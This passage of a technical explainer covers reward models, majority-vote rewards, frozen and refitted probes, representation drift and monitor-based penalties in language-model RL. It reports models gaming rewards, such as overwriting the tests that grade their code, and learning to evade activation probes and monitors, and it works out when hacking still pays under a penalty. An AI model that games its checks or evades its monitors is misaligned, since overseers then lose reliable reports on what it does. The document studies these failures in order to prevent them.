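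In long tasks, averaging the KL over steps can hide a single decisive choice. For example, an agent might take 1,000 actions, one of which can ruin the whole task. If the chance of the ruinous action rises from 1% to 50%, the KL at that step is about 1.6, but the average over all the steps is only 0.0016. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends comparing how often the two policies reach each situation instead of comparing their actions one at a time, which worked consistently better in its experiments. The χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than KL, also often gave better results. For the one-in-a-million answer that became a one-in-a-hundred answer, the χ² divergence is about 100.

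## Fixed reward models

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from a reference policy in pursuit of reward, but the reward model's scores determine which answers count as better. Freezing the reward model prevents the policy from changing that standard, but it also keeps the reward model from learning about the new kinds of answers the policy starts to produce.

### Turning comparisons into a score

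People find it hard to mark answers consistently out of ten and easier to say which of two answers is better, so reward models usually learn from pairs. The model gives each answer a score r, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

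Suppose the model scores two answers at 2 and 1. It predicts that people will prefer the first one 73% of the time. If the annotator prefers the first, the loss is 0.31. Otherwise, it is 1.31. Each update raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other one's, and the change is larger when the model gave the annotator's choice a lower probability.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the kinds of answers that people compared. The network also scores answers unlike any of these, but no annotator's choice supports those scores.

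Even for familiar answers, the score leaves out a lot. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward modeling as lossy compression, which reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and many other qualities to one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Traits that are easy to measure, such as length, deference and neat formatting, tend to survive the compression because annotators often liked the answers that had them. Freezing the reward model also preserves its bias toward long answers.

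### A scorer that follows the policy

Letting the scorer change can be worse than freezing it, as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) shows. In TTRL, a language model samples several answers to a question. The most common answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. This needs no labels, but the scorer is a vote among the policy's own outputs, so it changes whenever the policy does.

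Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove where this leads. Let y* be the policy's most common answer to a question and p its probability. The proof treats each answer's probability as separately adjustable, ignores the KL penalty, and assumes that y* always wins the vote. It goes as follows:

1. Only y* earns a reward, so the expected reward is p.
2. A gradient step of size η changes log p by about η·p·‖∇log p‖².
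3. Here ‖∇log p‖² equals (1 − p)² plus the sum of the other answers' squared probabilities. This is positive unless p = 1, so p rises at every step.
4. Since log p can never exceed 0, it has to converge, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that p converges to 1.

In the last step, p can't level off below 1, because the increase in step 2 disappears only when p reaches 1. The answer y* also keeps its lead, because each update pushes it up and every other answer down.

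This argument does not depend on which answer is correct. If the policy gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, six updates with a step size of 1 raise the first to 91%. Accuracy on the question rises from 60% to 91% if the first answer is right, and falls from 40% to 9% if it is wrong. The reward rises by the same amount in both cases.

Voting can still look like a success for a while. Suppose the policy's most common answer is right on 70% of questions, and the 60–40 split applies to all of them. Average accuracy starts at 54% and approaches 70% as the policy converges on its most common answers, a gain of 16 points without any labels. But the policy then gets the other 30% of questions wrong every time, and because it no longer samples the right answers to them, further training can't reinforce those answers.

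The vote doesn't always pick the more probable answer. With 15 samples, an answer with a probability of 60% wins the vote only about 79% of the time, and in the remaining fifth of cases the update favors the other answer. The model drifts toward the more probable answer on average, but a question with a close split can go either way.

Real networks share parameters across questions, which allows a worse outcome than the proof describes. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy could answer "0" to every mathematics problem and win every vote unanimously, much like the encoder that returns the same vector for every picture. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with different kinds of reward, and its performance collapsed during training with the majority-voting reward.

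Not every run with a voting reward ends badly. In the same paper's main comparison, TTRL brought this model to 67.8% on MATH-500, compared with 63.6% for ordinary prompting and 67.4% for a standard method that rewarded correct answers. A run can improve early and collapse later because sharpening a mostly correct policy helps only until its errors have hardened or it learns a shortcut that works for all questions. Without labels, an engineer can't tell from the reward when to stop training.

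Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative that evaluates the reasoning as well as the final answer. It measures, among other things, what share of the intermediate steps already make the response's own final answer the most likely of the candidates. This share was a strong signal of correctness on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, averaging 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. But the policy being trained supplies the probabilities, so training could also raise the share by making the policy commit to an answer from the first line. The proof that the method converges assumes that the reward rarely mistakes wrong reasoning for right, which might stop being true during training. On MATH-500, the method scored 68.2%, less than half a percentage point above voting.

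### Over-optimization of a frozen scorer

A frozen reward model removes this circularity because it was trained on choices people made before the policy started to change. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the downside of optimizing against a frozen model. Human labels were too expensive for a large set of experiments, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labeled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then graded the answers that those models scored highest.

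They optimized against the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The other way was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(α − β·log d)

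Here α reflects how useful the reward model is at the start, and β how quickly its errors reduce the gain. Both curves rise and then fall, while the score from the smaller model keeps rising. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and the gain is gone by d = 4. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at about 37% of the distance at which the gain disappears.

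Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A KL penalty did not noticeably improve the gold score at a given distance, so in these experiments it acted much like stopping early. The best-of-n result is perhaps more informative, because nothing learns during best-of-n sampling. Picking the top-scoring answer from a large enough sample still selects answers that the reward model overrates, so over-optimization doesn't require co-adaptation. According to Wang and colleagues, later work found the same decline in methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

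### How Cooper keeps its reward model honest

*Cooper*, published in August 2025, reports a more recent collapse with a much better reward model. This model takes a mathematics problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. It was trained on 58,700 solutions for which a checking program and another language model agreed about correctness. On VerifyBench, a test for such graders, its accuracy was 89.42%, higher than that of a competing model six times its size.

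That accuracy did not protect it once it was frozen. The collapse began near step 120 of about 195, and accuracy kept falling after that. The final results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, in percent, were as follows:

| Source of reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 74.10 | 54.63 | 20.17 |
| Frozen reward model | 30.78 | 29.70 | 1.43 |
| Reward model updated with the policy | 77.02 | 58.05 | 23.22 |
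| Checking program alone | 76.44 | 57.55 | 23.33 |

Training against the frozen reward model left the policy far worse than it was before training. The same happened to a second policy, built on Llama 3.2-1B. The KL penalty in these runs was very weak (coefficient 0.001), so a stronger one might have delayed the collapse.

The version that avoided the collapse updates the reward model after every policy update, and the choice of training data is what makes this reasonable. For each problem, the procedure is:

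1. The policy writes 16 solutions, and the reward model's scores for them drive the policy's update.
2. A checking program compares each final answer with the reference answer, and the system picks one solution that passes.
3. A language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the new answer no longer matches.
4. The reward model takes a step on the Bradley–Terry loss, with the original solution as the preferred answer and the rewritten one as the other.

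If a problem yields no valid pair, the reward model skips it. The policy supplies only the text, while the labels come from reference answers and a program that neither the policy nor the reward model can alter. The reward model therefore keeps training on the policy's current way of writing without relying on the policy to determine what is correct.

The checking program is more reliable when it accepts a solution than when it rejects one. On VerifyBench, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct (345 of 360). But it recognized only 63% of the correct solutions, mostly because it failed to extract answers written in unusual formats. Of the solutions it rejected, 28% were correct, which is why *Cooper* does not use the policy's rejected solutions as bad examples. The rewritten solutions are safer because a model rewrote them to be wrong. The program also confirms that they are wrong,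 but this is weaker evidence than when it accepts a solution as correct.

The reason these updates stop the exploitation is less obvious. A wrong solution that the reward model scores highly still fails the program's check, so it can't become a good example, and it isn't used as a bad one either. The training pairs therefore don't correct the exploit directly. The two texts in each pair have nearly the same style but different final answers, which probably trains the reward model to base its score on the answer and ignore the style. The constant small changes to the reward model may also close loopholes before the policy learns to use them reliably.

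Training stayed stable with the frozen reward model but collapsed with the updated one. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this difference, because the updated model's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed near 89.7% throughout, almost the same as the frozen model's 89.42%.

As the last row of the table shows, using the checking program alone as the reward worked nearly as well as updating the reward model, which added about half a percentage point on average across five benchmarks. An engineer with a reference answer for every problem could therefore do without the learned reward model and its extra computation. *Cooper* doesn't include a run in which the reward model kept learning from weaker evidence, such as its own scores, so the result is evidence that updating with outside labels is safe, but little evidence about updating in general.

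### When new evidence is worse than old

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, published in June 2026, freezing the reward model was safer because the visible reward included a bonus for the wrong behavior. In one task, a robot arm should reach for a target, but it also gets 50 points for staying in a small region for 15 steps in a row. In another, a four-legged robot gets a bonus for hitting the ground hard enough to disturb a sensor.

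A live reward model would soon be trained on examples in which the arm held still and received 50 points, and it would learn to predict 50 points for holding still. That prediction would match the outside evidence, but the evidence is wrong. The frozen reward model was trained on data collected before the agent had found the bonus, so it did not learn to predict 50 points for holding still.

The frozen model was good enough in five of the seven tasks, and the failures had different causes.

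The clearest failure with a frozen reward model came in Absent Supervisor, a grid world in which the shortest route crosses a cell that the agent should always avoid. The visible reward penalizes crossing the cell only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present during pretraining but absent half the time afterwards. With the frozen reward model, nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true objective. The visible reward also stayed low, so the agent had not found a loophole that raised it. The reward model had probably never learned what to predict for a scene without the supervisor.

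In Tomato Watering, the agent can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. A reward model that receives only the image can't distinguish this from real watering, whether the model is frozen or still being trained. The policy exploited errors in the frozen model itself in only one run, which was among the ten with the four-legged robot.

The study's own method lets the reward model keep learning but screens what it learns from. When a new experience brings a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, the program does the following:

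1. It makes two copies of the agent's networks and trains both for the same number of steps, adding the new experience to only one copy's data.
2. It runs the two resulting policies and scores them with the current reward model and value network, which stay frozen during the comparison.
3. It keeps the experience only if the policy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

In a task where the agent should push a box upward, a cell at the bottom gives 5 points each time the agent presses it. A copy of the agent trained on that experience learns to push the box down. The current reward model already assigns reward to upward moves and doesn't yet predict the 5 points, so it scores this copy lower and the program discards the experience. In a version where this cell is at the top and collecting the points does no harm, the program keeps all the experience and the agent learns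 the best policy.

If the evaluation of each policy is off by at most ε, then keeping an experience can lower true performance by at most 2ε, because the higher-scoring policy's score might be ε too high and the other's ε too low. This bound applies to a single decision, so an agent that keeps many slightly harmful experiences could lose much more in total.

The method did about as well as training on the true objective in all seven tasks, including Absent Supervisor. On the simulated robots, it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training. In Tomato Watering, it needed a model of the environment that the bucket could not distort, so the comparison with the frozen baseline isn't fair. The method also depends on clean early data. Without any pretraining, the agent exploited the bonus as an ordinary one would, and if the reward model already rewards the wrong behavior when screening starts,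 the program will let more of it through. The screening also became less reliable when the grid contained ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change.

A simpler filter, which discarded every experience with a surprising reward, fell short of the best performance because it also discarded useful surprises. Freezing the reward model is the extreme case of that filter, because no later experience can change the model. Freezing suits tasks where the early data cover what matters.

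### Ways to update a reward model

Periodically refitting the reward model is a compromise between freezing it permanently and updating it constantly. In iterated human feedback, engineers sample answers from the current policy, ask people to compare them, refit the reward model and freeze it again for another round of policy training. The schedule resembles that of a target network, except that each round of comparisons adds evidence from outside the learned models.

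Sampling from the current policy matters because it shows annotators the answers that exploit the reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates answers with a certain flaw, and one answer in a thousand has it before training. Among 10,000 pairs sampled at that point, only about 20 compare a flawed answer with a sound one. Once over-optimization has led the policy to produce the flaw half the time, about 5,000 pairs do, and if annotators label them, their choices will quickly correct the score.

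However, Wang and colleagues cite research in which repeated refitting reduced over-optimization only with certain ways of updating the model and carrying over data from earlier rounds. One likely difficulty is that a reward model refitted only on the latest answers becomes less accurate on older ones, and the policy could then return to an exploit that an earlier round had fixed. New human comparisons in every round are also slow and expensive. Some systems therefore use another language model to compare the answers, which is cheaper but builds that model's biases into the reward.

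In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to keep the reward model up to date without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's activations along with its text. A small added component extracts information from the activations and combines it with the reward model's representation of the answer. At the start of training, the score depends only on the original representation, and the combined one gradually gets more weight. After each policy update, R2M trains only the added component and the final scoring layer. Keeping the underlying language model frozen limits the computation needed.

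Activations are a plausible source of information because Huang and colleagues found that, in deep layers of the policy, two answers that people had judged alike had more similar activations than two that people had judged differently. Adding R2M to a reinforcement learning method raised the win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, and by 6.3% on summaries.

The updates are harder to defend in principle. For each prompt, R2M takes the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest and trains it to prefer the first to the second. If a flawed answer scores 2 and a sound one scores 1, the update widens the gap in favor of the flawed answer. An extra term in the loss further increases the differences between scores. This makes the reward model more confident in the ranking it already had, much as majority voting makes a policy more confident in its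 most common answer.

The activations give the reward model information about how the policy has changed, but not about whether the new answers are good. They may also give the policy another way to raise its score, since training reinforces whatever internal states earn high rewards. R2M shares this risk with methods that use probes as rewards. The measured gains suggest that neither problem did serious harm in runs of that length, though much longer runs would be a harder test.

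| Method | What moves besides the policy | What the scorer's updates are fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | Nothing | No updates after the original comparisons |
| Iterated human feedback | Reward model, between rounds | People's comparisons of current answers |
| Language model as annotator | Reward model, between rounds or continuously | Another model's comparisons of current answers |
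| *Cooper* | Reward model, at every step | Reference answers and a checking program |
| R2M | Scoring layer and added component, at every step | The reward model's own ranking |
| Majority voting | The vote, at every step | The policy's own answers |

Engineers can also use several reward models and keep them all frozen. Wang and colleagues report that ensembles substantially reduced over-optimization in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning. This fits the experiment in which 30 separately trained listeners were much harder to exploit than one. However, an ensemble still adds no evidence about new answers.

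### Does updating both parts solve the problem?

*Cooper* argues that reward hacking is a fundamental problem with static reward models and that training the reward model alongside the policy addresses it, but its results don't quite support this. The checking program was also static, and the policies trained on it did not collapse. The frozen reward model failed because it was a learned approximation with errors that the policy could exploit. Updating the reward model helped, but the updates relied on the checking program.

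Wang and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that a policy and its evaluator can converge on shared shortcuts if nothing outside the loop keeps them on task. They cite URPO, which combines the policy and the reward model in a single training step. When URPO used only rewards it generated itself, it often failed to develop a reliable evaluator, and it needed human preference data to develop one. Majority voting is the extreme case, in which the policy is its own evaluator and can take the shortcut of making its answers agree.

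These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different training data. A reward model that kept updating did well in *Cooper*, where its labels came from reference answers, but would have learned the wrong goal in the robot tasks, where its labels came from a faulty reward. Freezing kept out new evidence in both cases, which hurt in *Cooper* and helped in the robot tasks. So whether to freeze a reward model depends mainly on whether the new evidence from training will be better than the evidence the model has already learned from.

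Some researchers hope that competition between the policy and the reward model can replace new labels. In adversarial preference optimization, the policy trains to score well while the reward model trains against the policy's latest answers, without fresh human comparisons at every step. This should remove exploits faster than a passive refit. But a reward model that learns to give those answers lower scores needs some evidence that they are bad. If the policy has really improved, the same training would penalize the improvement.

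Shared shortcuts would also be harder to notice than ordinary over-optimization. In the *Cooper* run with a frozen reward model, a reward near 1.0 on hard problems was a warning sign. When the reward model is also being trained, a steady reward might mean that each part is limiting the other's errors, or that both have learned the same mistake. Only a test that neither part learns from, such as accuracy on problems with known answers, can distinguish these cases.

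Most of what people want from a chat assistant can't be checked against a known correct answer, so the outside evidence has to be human judgment, but people also make systematic errors. Wang and colleagues describe research in which stronger models trained by weaker supervisors looked good on the qualities the supervisors could judge, at the expense of qualities they couldn't. If annotators can't spot a fabricated citation, a new round of comparisons won't lower the answer's score and may raise it, because the citation makes the answer look better researched.

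## Frozen monitors and probes

A monitor is a detector for one kind of unwanted behavior, such as fabricating citations. Some monitors are language models that take the answer as input, and others are probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input. A fabricated citation can fool an annotator who sees only the answer, but a probe can sometimes detect signs of uncertainty about it in the activations. Engineers can use a monitor on a finished model or during training, where its output serves as a reward, a penalty or a reason to discard a sample. During training they usually freeze the monitor, for the same reasons that they freeze a reward model.

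A probe-based monitor consists of the probe and the model that produces the activations it reads. If that model is the one in training, part of the monitor still changes when the probe is frozen.

### Two designs of frozen probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its score depends on the text y and on the parameters of the model that processes the text:

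probe on the live model: z = w·h(y; θ) + b

probe on a frozen copy: z = w·h(y; θ₀) + b

Here h is the activation, and w and b are the probe's parameters, which stay fixed in both designs. θ denotes the live model's current parameters, and θ₀ denotes their values when the engineers trained the probe.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the probe reads the first and flags positive values. An answer with an invented fact produces (3, 0), so it scores 3. If training makes the model write a true answer instead, the activation might be (−2, 0) and the score −2, which is what the engineers wanted. But a probe on the live model would also give −2 if the model kept the invented fact and its activation for the same text became (−2, 3). The second number now indicates the invented fact, but the probe doesn't read it. The probe hasn't changed, but the first number no longer tracks invented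 facts as it did when the probe was trained.

With a frozen copy, the invented fact produces (3, 0) however long training lasts, and the live model can change its score only by writing something else. The copy and the probe together act as a frozen reward model with a very small final layer, so the policy can still over-optimize against them, as it can against any fixed scorer. The design also requires keeping a second model in memory and running it on every answer.

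*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests the live-model design. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. The model wrote answers, a probe scored the activations behind each word, and the gradient passed back through the probe into a small set of added weights:

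loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β·KL

A positive z means the probe detects harm, and the first term is zero only when z is −1 or lower. The KL term keeps the model close to its original behavior on ordinary requests.

With a frozen probe, the model's activations soon crossed to the harmless side of the boundary, but its answers improved slightly at first and then stayed about as harmful. When the researchers refitted the probe after every model update, harmful answers became much rarer and the model kept most of its general ability. The trained model seldom refused outright. For example, when asked for a bomb-making tutorial, it said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

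The labels stayed fixed even though the probe was refit. Every refit used the same 1,500 labeled answers, half of them harmful, and passed them through the current model. The probe could therefore follow changes in how the model encoded harm, while the definition of harmful stayed the same. *Cooper* similarly used labels that the policy couldn't alter to keep its reward model reliable.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

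Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), used a frozen copy. In February 2026, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, described how they trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to correct its own hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. The method works as follows:

1. The original Gemma answers factual questions from a set of about 20,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, picks out the claims in the answers and checks them.
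2. The researchers train two monitoring probes on the original model's activations. One locates claims, and the other estimates whether a claim is false.
3. When the monitoring probes flag a claim, the live model chooses in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short response.
4. The frozen original processes that response. One of two further probes, trained on Gemini's grades, estimates from the frozen model's activations whether the correction or retraction is good.
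5. The reward is this estimate multiplied by grades for legibility and relevance, which the original model also supplies. Reinforcement learning then updates the live model.

The labels are based on web searches, which neither the probes nor the live model can influence. The probes make this evidence cheap enough to use at every step. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 steps with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. They also argue that a simple probe using features the model already has is less likely than a full reward model to learn a wrong rule from limited data.

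After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model on test questions. Three effects contributed:

| Effect | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10% |
| Corrections placed in the text lead to fewer false claims later in the same answer | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions deal with individual false claims | 13% |

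Only the first effect remains when the trained model runs by itself. The other two need the probes running while the model generates text. The 58% also depends on sampling 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and keeping the best, although a single sample did nearly as well.

Much of the in-context reduction didn't come from training either. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the paper, reports that the untrained model had an in-context reduction of 24.9% when the probes were used to choose where it intervened. The untrained model's total reduction was about 31%, so reinforcement learning and the extra sampling together added about 27 percentage points.

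The improvement doesn't seem to come from saying less. Without corrections in the text, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, and Gemini rated its answers better in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed, though MMLU fell by two points. The evaluation is weaker because Gemini also graded the final results, with the same prompts and tools that produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes would learn the mistake and the evaluation wouldn't catch it. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand to guard against this.

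They conclude that learning the intended behavior was easier for the live model than evading the probe, and add that further optimization might change this. The frozen copy may plausibly explain the success, but their main comparisons don't include a run with rewards from the live model's activations. Even in that design, the gradient wouldn't have passed through the probe, because reinforcement learning uses the score only as a number. The combination worked for 360 steps, but the experiment doesn't show how much the frozen copy contributed.

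### Reading the trained model with the old probes

Because the rewards came from the frozen copy, training could have changed the trained model's activations in any way that did not change its text. Prasad and colleagues therefore tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. They had the trained model write 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to select the best one, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The system fixed or retracted essentially the same share of claims in both cases.

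This is useful because the finished system doesn't have to keep the original model in memory. It also suggests that 360 steps of this training left the relevant features roughly unchanged. But the test used a single random seed and one setting, in which the corrections stayed out of the main text. It also measured only whether the probes could pick a good candidate out of 32. A probe could assign much higher or lower scores than before and still pass, as long as the best candidates stayed near the top. Choosing among 32 candidates had added little to the headline result, so the test might also have missed a somewhat worse ranking.

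The experiment also didn't test what would happen if rewards came from the live activations. Goodfire describes the transfer as "only a first data point".

### The argument over training on interpretability

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called Goodfire's plans an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique". The objection is that any interpretability tool becomes less reliable once training optimizes against it. A model penalized for bad thoughts may keep having them in a form the tool can't detect, leaving the engineers with neither the improvement nor a way to notice that it failed. Goodfire also hopes to break each update into meaningful components and choose which to apply. One participant replied that this would help only if the engineers understood every component correctly, because the pressure would otherwise shift to the parts they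 didn't understand.

Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, had already conceded part of this in the essay that started the discussion, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He agrees that sending gradients through a probe usually teaches the model to evade the probe. But he argues that the details matter, and cites the frozen copy as a simple change that has held up under substantial training. To keep an independent check, he proposes using one set of interpretability tools in training and another for testing. Tools used in training have to use little compute, whereas a test before release can be slow and thorough. He calls such solutions hypothetical and notes that the two sets may share assumptions about how models store information, in which case one failure could affect both.

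In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) defends this research without endorsing the use of such techniques in the most advanced models. All training optimizes some proxy for what people want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle why a proxy based on activations must be worse than one based on behavior. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behavior is to learn. Critics in the replies answered that engineers need a detector that training never touched. If training removes every bad sign they can measure, they can't tell an honest model from one whose bad signs they can no longer detect. One critic also worried that companies would use any technique that helps until somebody showed that it was harmful.

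A frozen copy partly meets the demand for an untouched detector, since no reward depends on the live model's activations and researchers can still examine them afterwards. The transfer test is therefore important despite its small scale, as a first check on whether those activations are still readable.

Nanda is more worried about refitting a probe during training than about freezing one. After training against a frozen probe, engineers can probably fit a new one, but repeated refits might push the model toward representations that no probe can read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides some evidence against this worry. After a model was trained with continuously refitted probes, a new linear probe separated harmful from harmless text about as well as one trained on the original model. The same was true of honest and dishonest text in a second experiment,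 with Qwen3-14B. This is reassuring, but a new linear probe is the same kind of tool as those used in training, so it isn't the independent test that the critics want.

In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview published by The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026, Goodfire's representatives acknowledged that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be applied to frontier models yet.

### Probes that go out of date

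A frozen probe can also fail when nothing in training rewards the model for fooling it, because models change how they encode information as they learn. This change is called representation drift. In a July 2026 paper, Dingeto measured it in small models. In all three runs, probes that had worked at one point in training fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps.

The information was still there. Dingeto passed the same texts through the old and new versions of a model, which gave about 7,000 pairs of activations, and fitted a map from one version to the other:

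h_old ≈ M·h_new + c

Instead of the new activation h_new, the old probe then takes M·h_new + c as input, where M is a matrix and c is a constant offset. Fitting this map doesn't require labels for whether a text is harmful or true, because the map only has to match two activations of the same text.

This realignment restored the probes in all nine cases that Dingeto tried. Six of these seem to have been transfers between separately trained models, where the original probes had also failed, leaving only three that tested drift within one model. Rotation of the activations alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Recovering nearly all of it required a more general change in 16 to 64 directions, and changes in only one or four directions recovered almost none.

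Realignment can't recover information that the model has stopped storing, as happened when Dingeto trained models to match their own reconstructions. It also requires the old model, or at least its saved activations. Engineers who keep the checkpoint on which they trained a probe can therefore either run the probe on that checkpoint or use the checkpoint as the reference for a realignment.

Larger models drift too, but less uniformly. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two finished models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models in ways common before deployment. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that only resemble unsafe ones. Duan measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5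 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | Cases that lost at least 0.05 | Cases that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights less precisely) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| The same fine-tuning on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The median losses in AUC are small, but AUC can overstate how well a monitor will work in deployment, where false alarms must be rare. With false alarms limited to 1%, the share of harmful requests that the harmfulness probes detected typically fell by 10 percentage points after an update, even though their median AUC fell by only 0.024.

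The probe's subject mattered about as much as the kind of update. Across all updates, 57% of cases with personal-information probes lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of cases with probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones. The unsafe-request probes stayed fairly stable even when Duan fine-tuned the models on refusals, so training a behavior doesn't necessarily spoil the probe for it. Duan tried realignment without labels on 111 outdated cases, and it repaired all of them.

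An alternative is to build a probe that needs less repair. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), the probe's input is how an activation compares with the activations of a fixed set of anchor texts, rather than the activation itself. If the whole activation space rotates, the angles between activations stay the same. The paper confirms that ordinary probes often go out of date after fine-tuning on refusals, but that quantization barely affects them. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best anchored probes lost at most 1.2 points on average, and none crossed the paper's threshold for being out of date.

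### Why one probe survived and another didn't

Dingeto's probes became useless, while Goodfire's seemed unaffected. The amount and kind of training probably explain most of the difference. Goodfire taught a finished 12-billion-parameter model one narrow skill in 360 steps, and its other abilities barely changed. Dingeto's models were far smaller and went through about four times as many steps of general training. Step size depends on the settings, so step counts alone are a poor measure of how much a model changed, but a model that is still learning its main task is more likely to reorganize its activations.

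Duan's results fall between the two. Like Goodfire's, they came from finished models and fairly light fine-tuning, and more than half of the probes lost little. But a large minority got clearly worse, depending on what they detected. Goodfire's hallucination probes might have been of a kind that loses little. Picking a good candidate out of 32 is also a loose test, which may have hidden some loss. McGrath lists drift and co-adaptation between parts of a model among the problems that Goodfire still has to solve.

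In both Dingeto's and Duan's experiments, the drift was a side effect of ordinary training. The experiments do not show whether a map fitted without labels would also repair a probe that training had optimized directly against.

### Penalizing or excluding flagged samples

Even a probe that stays accurate makes mistakes, and their effect depends on whether the training program subtracts a penalty from a flagged sample's reward or excludes the sample from the update. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 paper, compares these and other measures against reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole. In the main setting, Qwen3-4B learned to solve programming problems but could also overwrite the tests that graded its code. With no monitor, it ended up using the loophole in about 79% of its answers to test problems.

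With a perfect monitor, penalties kept reward hacking at about 0%. With exclusion, it rose slightly, to 0.9%, which surprised the researchers because no successful hack had contributed to an update. The training data probably still included related attempts that didn't count as hacks.

The difference between penalties and exclusion grew with less accurate monitors. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time during training. Penalties based on its flags prevented reward hacking completely, but with exclusion the model learned to hack in one run. A language model judge was right only about half the time. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, but with exclusion the model learned to hack in two of the three runs.

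The rewards explain much of this. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, and an honest answer that failed the tests earned 0.5. Suppose the monitor catches a share a of the hacks and each one caught loses P points. The average reward for hacking is then

3.5 − a·P

With a = 0.9 and P = 3, this is 0.8, which is still more than the reward for an honest failure. A model that can't solve a problem therefore does better by hacking, even though the monitor catches nine attempts in ten. Hacking stops being the better option only when P is greater than 3/a, or about 3.3 points here. Hacking of this kind occurred in one run with a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, and the average rate of reward hacking with that monitor was 15%.

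Exclusion has no setting like P. It removes caught hacks from the update, but every hack the monitor misses keeps its full 3.5 points. A better monitor makes misses rarer but never removes the incentive to hack. Exclusion also shrinks the batch, so when the monitor flags most samples, the few hacks it misses make up a larger share of what remains.

The formula also shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide. Accuracy counts false alarms as well as missed hacks, but only missed hacks reward the behavior. The judge that was right half the time still caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Its many false alarms penalized sound solutions, so the model learned less about programming. Across the experiments, models trained with more accurate monitors programmed better, but monitor accuracy had no statistically significant relation to the rate of reward hacking. At the same accuracy, exclusion reduced programming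 ability by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that training against a monitor can also teach a model to evade it, even when the monitor is highly accurate. Monitors that revealed more to the model through its rewards suppressed reward hacking better, but the model learned to evade them more often. This is a reason to be cautious about penalties, which give the model more to learn from than exclusion does. In two other settings, medical conversations and written biographies, monitors redesigned using these findings cut reward hacking from between 70% and 100% to zero.
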